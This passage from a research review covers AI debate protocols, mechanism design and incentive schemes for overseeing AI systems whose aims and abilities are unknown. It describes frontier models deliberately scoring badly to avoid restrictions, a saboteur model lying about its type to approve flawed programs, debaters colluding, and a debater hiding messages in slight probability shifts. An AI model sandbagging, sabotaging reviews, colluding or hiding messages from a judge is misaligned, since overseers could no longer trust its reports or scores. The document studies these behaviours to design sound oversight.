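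In a single debate, picking a subclaim at random guarantees Bob a minimum chance of winning whatever Alice does, but it isn't always his best reply. If Alice always lied about the second subclaim, for example, he would do better to pick that one every time. After enough repetitions, his chance of exposing a lie is so close to 1 that no other strategy could add much, so honesty is very nearly dominant.

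This is still a stronger guarantee than a Stackelberg equilibrium. It holds for each question separately instead of on average, and Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but neither their preprint nor the one on prover-estimator debate contains an experiment.

### A limit on treating human judgement as a black box

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for such arguments if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. Suppose Bob and the judge work together, see the whole argument, and may ask m questions. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, some set of bottom-level claims would overturn the answer if all were false, yet Bob and the judge examine any of them with a probability of at most m/ρᵈ. They usually can't tell whether those claims are true. To be right at least 90% of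 the time, they need at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions, or 820 in the example with ten levels. The proof assumes that all the bottom-level questions are different.

The new limit is consistent with the result that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits. That result counts only the judge's reading and assumes Bob already knows where the mistake is, while the new limit also counts Bob's questions.

A protocol could avoid the limit by using more than the answers, as some classical proof systems do when they exploit the inner workings of the calculation they check. Li and colleagues doubt this could work for human judgement, because it would require something like the source code of that judgement.

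### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate also relies on Bob trying to win. Two copies of the same model might share an aim and agree not to expose each other. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the judge could avoid this risk by running Bob's part as an ordinary program, since Bob only solves a linear program and picks at random. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows more generally that a debate whose honest opponent is efficient reduces to an argument by a single prover, with the same guarantees.

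In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi design such single-prover protocols for certain computations that consult a black box, including robust ones, whose results stay the same if a small share of the black box's answers change. The protocols require substantially more work from the judge than debate does.

Guan and colleagues reduce that work by rewinding the AI system. The judge saves the system's state, asks a question, restores the state and asks another. The system can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question. In a test in which an image classifier served as the black box, the judge made about 76 queries to check a computation that made up to 67 million. Checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation made more than about seven million queries, not counting a one-time preparation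 step. The guarantee also fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't rewind.

### Learning to win

A winning strategy helps only if training finds it. Lechner and colleagues model debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and learn only from its verdicts, without seeing the true answers. In some cases, debaters who compete never learn to answer correctly, while debaters who cooperate to learn from the judge make at most a fixed number of mistakes. Competition can therefore be a worse way than cooperation to learn from a judge, even if it is a good way to check an answer.

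The judge's errors can also multiply. For any fixed number c above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that debaters can learn with c mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs k times, every learner makes on the order of c × k mistakes. With c = 10, a judge who errs in 1% of debates could leave the debaters wrong about 10% of the time, ignoring constants. By contrast, in ordinary learning from labelled examples, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to the error rate of the labels.

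### True statements that carry a hidden message

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a judge can reach the right verdict and still learn something else that Alice chose to convey. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to suggest that neglect caused the damage. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only true evidence, while favouring evidence that points towards neglect.

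One version of doubly-efficient debate is for questions on which human answers vary. At each step, Alice states the probability of a "yes". Both debaters then contribute to a random number that determines the answer, so neither can control it alone. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it by asking the question repeatedly. Even for a computation in which errors have little effect on the result, the proof requires more than 19 million repetitions.

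The debate has to allow small errors because everyone is estimating from samples, so Alice can raise every probability slightly if the hidden fact is true and lower it slightly if it is false. In the same example, a shift of less than 1/2,400 hardly affects her chance of winning. But the information in the transcript grows with the number of steps times the square of the shift. After about six million (2,400²) steps, a shift near the limit could reveal a substantial part of the hidden fact.

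Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Over 10,000 steps, this would expose a persistent shift of 1/15,000. An honest Alice would still win at least 60% of debates about true claims, while an Alice with a larger persistent shift would win less than 1%. But the judge has more to check, and errors that change direction could cancel out in the average. The theorem also covers only one way of sending a hidden message, and Alice could send one through her choice of which true arguments to present.

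### Correct answers and honest answers

The theorems on debate are mostly about correct answers, while honesty means reporting what one believes. Suppose someone asks Alice for the last digit of the smaller prime factor of the 600-digit number. It must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she has no feasible way to find out which. If she is honest, she will say that each is about equally likely, and if she had to name one digit, she would usually be wrong.

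The guarantees of prover-estimator debate and of the protocol by Li and colleagues do not apply here, because they require Alice to be able to answer her own subclaims. AISI notes that if no perfect answer exists, the theorem on prover-estimator debate allows the debate to produce any output. AISI would prefer a protocol that returns the model's best guess in such cases, and it hopes that aiming for honesty alone might require less computation and less stability in the arguments.

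AISI tentatively defines an answer as honest if no small program that can call on the model's own abilities could tell the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. Alice's claim that the 600-digit number is prime would not count as honest, because the Miller-Rabin test can show that it is false, but a guess at the last digit would. Nobody has yet shown that a debate can guarantee honesty in this sense with less computation.

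Human error can also make honesty a losing strategy. At the bottom level, debate rewards Alice for agreeing with the human judge. If people share a mistaken belief, Alice may have to repeat it to win, even when she knows it is false. AISI lists protection against such systematic errors as another open problem.

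## Can a designer compute the right rules without knowing what the AI system wants or can do?

A debate gives a system a reason to be honest only if it wants to win, and a scoring rule only if it wants a good score. A designer who doesn't know what a system wants can list the possible types of system, estimate how likely each one is, and look for the rule that does best on average while keeping every listed type honest. How hard this search is depends on whether the rule may use lotteries or payments, and on which lies the system can tell.

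### Letting a computer write the rules

Conitzer argues that a computer should design a custom mechanism when no general one suits the problem. Conitzer and Sandholm proposed this approach, called automated mechanism design, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (2002). The computer receives a finite list of outcomes, each participant's possible types with their probabilities, and each type's value for every outcome. It then looks for the truthful rule that maximizes the average value of social welfare or another objective. The rule has to work only for the listed types, so it may succeed even where the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no rule can work for all preferences. However, the computer has to start again for every new problem.

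In an example from Conitzer and Sandholm, Emma is equally likely to be type A or type B, and Frank has only one type. There are no payments.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma, type A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Emma, type B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Frank | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best truthful rule without lotteries chooses outcome 1 for type B and outcome 2 for type A, for an average welfare of 5. Outcome 3 would be better than outcome 2 for type A, because Frank values it at 4, but Emma would then claim to be type B to get outcome 1. With a lottery, the operator can toss a coin between outcomes 2 and 3 when Emma reports type A. She then gets 1 on average, the same as she would get by lying, and average welfare rises to 5.5.

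Lotteries also make the best rule easier to find. The unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome after each combination of reports. Average welfare and the honesty conditions are all sums of these probabilities multiplied by known numbers, so the search is a linear program. With two participants, ten types each and five outcomes, the program has 500 unknowns and 1,800 honesty conditions. Solving it takes polynomial time for any fixed number of participants, whether the rule must make honesty a dominant strategy or only be Bayesian truthful. It becomes impractical with many participants, since ten participants with ten types each can submit ten billion combinations of reports. The resulting rule is truthful only in expectation.

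If the rule can't use lotteries, every probability must be 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the problem is then NP-complete without payments, even with two participants and social welfare as the objective. Their proof for dominant strategies reuses the problem of the host who wants a long guest list without feuds. Each participant privately has one potential guest in mind. If both have the same guest in mind, each gets 2 if the rule invites that guest and 1 if it doesn't. If they have two feuding guests in mind, the best rule gives one participant an enormous benefit and the other 1. The participant who gets 1 could pretend to have the rival guest in mind, so that their reports match, and would then get 2 if the rule invites that guest but suffer a heavy loss if it doesn't. A truthful rule therefore can't invite both feuding guests, and the one with the highest welfare gives the longest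 possible guest list.

This hardness depends on the ban on payments. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Open problem* that finding the best deterministic rule without payments is NP-hard even if only one participant reports anything. The problem is easy if payments are unrestricted and don't count as a loss of welfare, because VCG solves it. Conitzer leaves open the case in between, where honesty is a dominant strategy, nobody ends up with a loss, and the payments among participants always add up to zero.

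### When some lies are impossible

So far, every type could claim to be any other. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) studies a single participant who can imitate only certain other types. For example, a person with large debts and no job can't easily pass for a wealthy one.

This is called partial verification, and it can make the revelation principle fail. Suppose loan applicants are weak, average or strong, and each can pass for one grade better than they are but not two. A bank wants to lend to average and strong applicants. If it lends to everyone who reports "average", the weak applicants will report that too. If it lends only to those who report "strong", the average applicants can lie to get loans and the weak ones can't, so the bank lends to exactly the applicants it wants, but only because some of them lie.

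The revelation principle holds in this setting if and only if imitation is transitive, meaning that if type A can pass for type B and B can pass for type C, then A can pass for C. Zhang and colleagues prove that when this condition fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, with or without lotteries, even if there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences.

When the condition holds, a linear program still finds the best truthful rule if the rule can use lotteries. If it can't, finding the best rule is NP-hard with just three outcomes, even if the outcomes lie along a line and each type prefers those nearer to its favourite. But Zhang and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that works when all types rank the outcomes identically and agree on how much each is worth. For example, every borrower wants the lowest interest rate, and the bank only wants to know who deserves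 it.

The algorithm represents each type as a water pipe from a source to a drain, with one valve for each outcome, ordered from worst to best. Closing a valve gives the type that outcome, with whatever loss this causes the designer. If one type can imitate another, open channels lead from the imitated type's pipe to the imitator's at every level. If the imitated type got a better outcome than the imitator, water would flow through a channel past the imitator's closed valve. Stopping the water with the smallest total loss therefore gives the truthful rule with the smallest loss, and standard algorithms find it quickly.

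Lotteries can still matter a lot in this case. Suppose two types can imitate each other and both value three outcomes at 1, 2 and 3. The designer must give the middle outcome to the first type and anything except the middle outcome to the second. No deterministic truthful rule can do this, because one type would gain by imitating the other. But an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is also worth 2, so giving the second type that lottery removes the reason to imitate. Zhang and colleagues find the best rule with lotteries about as quickly as the best one without. For each level of value to the participant, they first find the lottery with the smallest expected loss to the designer, and then run the same algorithm with those losses.

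### Abilities that a system can hide but not fake

Bergemann and colleagues base their framework on the fact that an AI system can hide a skill but can't fake one. In the simplest version, one type can claim to be another if it can take every action the other can and is at least as well informed. So if type A can claim to be B, and B can claim to be C, then A can also claim to be C, and the revelation principle still holds.

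Their version of the principle also has to cover what the system does after reporting. The system reports its type, and the designer recommends a plan for each situation. The system then learns something privately, such as whether a program has a flaw, and acts. Bergemann and colleagues show that a scheme in which the system reports honestly and follows the plan can produce any behaviour that a designer can bring about with one exchange of messages before the system acts.

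The usual proof still works even though some lies are impossible. A more capable system can send every message that a less capable one can, so any lie it could tell under the new rules was already available to it under the old ones, where that lie would not have benefited it.

### Lying and then disobeying

The rules must make being both honest and obedient the system's best strategy, because a system can lie about its type and then ignore the plan meant for the type it claimed to be. Suppose an AI system reviews programs, half of which are flawed. The system can tell which programs are flawed, but the designer never finds out, so the reward can't depend on whether a program is flawed. The system is either loyal or a saboteur, and either type can pretend to be the other. The table shows how much each type values approving a program. Rejecting one is worth nothing to either type.

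| | Approving a sound program | Approving a flawed program |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal system | 3 | 2 |
| Saboteur | 1 | 4 |

The designer wants a loyal system to approve only sound programs and a saboteur to reject every program. If the system claims to be loyal, the designer pays it 2.50 for each program it rejects. A loyal system then approves the sound programs, rejects the flawed ones, and gets an average of 2.75 per program. If the system confesses to sabotage, it must reject every program and gets a fixed reward for each.

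If a saboteur claimed to be loyal and then followed the loyal system's plan, it would get only 1.75 on average. A fixed reward of 2 would then be enough to make it confess, and a loyal system would have no reason to confess falsely. But the saboteur can average 3.25 by claiming to be loyal, rejecting the sound programs for 2.50 each, and approving the flawed ones. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward a confession with at least 3.25, and loyal systems would then confess to sabotage.

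No other rewards work either. Let r be the extra reward for rejecting a program after a claim of loyalty. It has to be between 2 and 3, or a loyal system would disobey. The loyal system then averages (3 + r)/2 and the lying saboteur averages (4 + r)/2, so the saboteur always gets half a point more.

Bergemann and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test called nested cyclical monotonicity, which applies the cyclical monotonicity test for allocation rules at two levels. The inner level covers obedience. Let U(t, a, s) be the value to type t of taking action a after learning s, and let p(s) be the action that its plan prescribes. For every list s₁, s₂, ..., sₖ of things it might learn,

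U(t, p(s₁), s₁) + ... + U(t, p(sₖ), sₖ) ≥ U(t, p(s₂), s₁) + ... + U(t, p(s₁), sₖ).

A plan passes only if exchanging its prescribed actions in a cycle doesn't raise the total. The loyal system's plan passes because its total is 3, and approving only flawed programs would give 2. The same plan would fail for a saboteur, because the exchange would raise the total from 1 to 4. The designer in the example therefore asks the saboteur to reject everything.

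The outer level covers honesty. Let G(t, t′) be the most that type t can earn on average, rewards included, by claiming to be t′ and then doing whatever suits it best. For every circle of types in which each can pass for the next,

G(t₁, t₁) + ... + G(tₖ, tₖ) ≥ G(t₁, t₂) + ... + G(tₖ, t₁).

In the example, with no reward for a confession, the left side is 2.75 + 0 and the right side is 0 + 3.25, so the test fails. Adding a fixed reward for either report raises both sides equally, so the test still fails. Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards based only on reports and actions can produce a policy (a plan for each type) if and only if every plan passes the inner test and some choice of rewards that secures obedience passes the outer test.

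The outer test is much easier to pass when imitation works in only one direction. Suppose only saboteurs can complete a certain difficult task, and the designer gives a reward of 3.50 per program to a system that completes it and then rejects everything. A saboteur now does best to reveal itself, and a loyal system can't claim the reward, so no circle of lies is left to check. With finitely many types and large enough rewards, a designer can always deter a system from hiding an ability that no weaker type can fake. Lies about aims are harder to deter, because any system may be able to claim any aim.

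### Testing a policy and finding the best one

If the designer has already chosen a policy, a linear program can decide in polynomial time whether any rewards would produce it. The program solves for the rewards for the prescribed actions, each type's average payoff from honesty, and the best payoff available after each possible lie and each thing the system might learn. The result covers only policies that don't randomize.

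The designer can find the best policy by testing every one only when the problem is small. With two types, two signals and two actions, there are 16 policies, but with ten types, ten signals and two actions, there are 2¹⁰⁰. Bergemann and colleagues give no general polynomial-time method for finding the best one. They suggest looking for problems in which types, signals and actions have a natural order and the designer needs to consider only policies that rise with it. VCG doesn't help here because it maximises a total that includes the AI system's utility, while the designer wants to maximise only the human's payoff.

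Both calculations also require the full list of types, including how much each type values every action. The designer doesn't have to know which type the system is, but a type missing from the list may gain from a lie that the calculation didn't account for. Nobody has such a list for a system whose aims emerged in training. Bergemann and colleagues suggest future work on rules that are robust to unknown abilities and information.

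### Should a system's test score decide what it may do?

Developers' safety policies often place stricter requirements on more capable models, which can give a model a reason to hide its abilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models deliberately did badly after researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions or unlearning. They also cite work by Jang and colleagues (2026) on models that avoid showing an ability during reinforcement learning so that training can't bring it out.

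The model is deliberately simple. The right action is a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI system knows this number, but its bias makes it prefer an action b higher than the right one. Its ability, c, is the highest action it can take. On a test of this ability, the system can score below its true ability but not above it. The designer sees the score and then sets a cap on the system's actions.

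If the designer knew the system's type, the best cap would be 1 − b, or c if that is lower. A tighter cap would limit the harm from bias but would also block high actions when they are right.

Suppose more capable systems are less biased, with b = 0.5 − 0.4c. A system with ability 0.6 gets a cap of 0.6, and one with ability 1 gets a cap of 0.9. The stronger system would do worse by scoring lower, and the weaker, more biased one can't reach the higher score, so the designer does as well as if it knew each system's ability and bias.

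Now suppose more capable systems are more biased, with b = 0.4c − 0.1. The ideal cap is 0.78 for an ability of 0.8 but only 0.70 for an ability of 1, so the strongest system would deliberately score 0.8. To keep systems honest, the cap must never fall as the score rises. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer then can't do better than to set the same cap for every system. If all abilities between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, that cap is about 0.75.

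If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the best rule sets a single cap for all systems of middling ability and allows the most capable systems more freedom.

The model assumes that the designer knows exactly how bias varies with ability, which is much of what a developer would want to find out. The negative result also depends on caps being the designer's only tool. If the designer could offer a large enough reward for a high score, strong systems would again have a reason to show their abilities, since weaker ones couldn't earn the reward.

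### Using systems' beliefs about one another

With two or more AI systems, the designer can use peer prediction to learn their aims and abilities as well as their answers. Suppose two systems review a program that is equally likely to be sound or flawed. If it is flawed, exactly one of them finds the flaw. Both would rather approve the program, but the designer wants them to approve it only if it is sound.

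A system that has found no flaw believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other hasn't either, while one that has found the flaw is certain that the other hasn't. As with the two reviewers, the designer uses a quadratic rule to score each report as a forecast of the other report. If the other system is honest, a system that found nothing scores 5/9 on average by reporting honestly and 1/3 by lying, and one that found the flaw scores 1 by reporting honestly and 7/9 by lying. The designer can tell from the two reports together whether the program is sound. The designer then prescribes the right action, forbids the other one, and adjusts the reward to cancel each system's preference for approving.

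Bergemann and colleagues prove that if each system has finitely many types and no two of its types have the same beliefs about the other systems, the designer can get the systems to follow any plans they are able to carry out. This holds even if the systems can tell any lie. Once the designer knows the beliefs, a simple formula gives the rewards, so the designer doesn't need to test whether a policy can be implemented. But the number of combinations of types still grows exponentially with the number of systems.

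The rewards may also have to be very large. Suppose one type thinks there is a 50% chance that the other system is loyal, a second type thinks the chance is 51%, and a lie could otherwise gain up to 1. Honesty then scores 0.0002 higher than lying on average, so the designer has to multiply the scores by 5,000. If the two types had identical beliefs, no multiple would be large enough.

Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark. It assumes that rewards are free and unlimited, and that the designer knows what each type believes about the others. The peer prediction method for language models by Qiu, Carroll and Allen avoids the second assumption by asking an expert model for the probabilities. Honesty is again only an equilibrium, and Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to future work.
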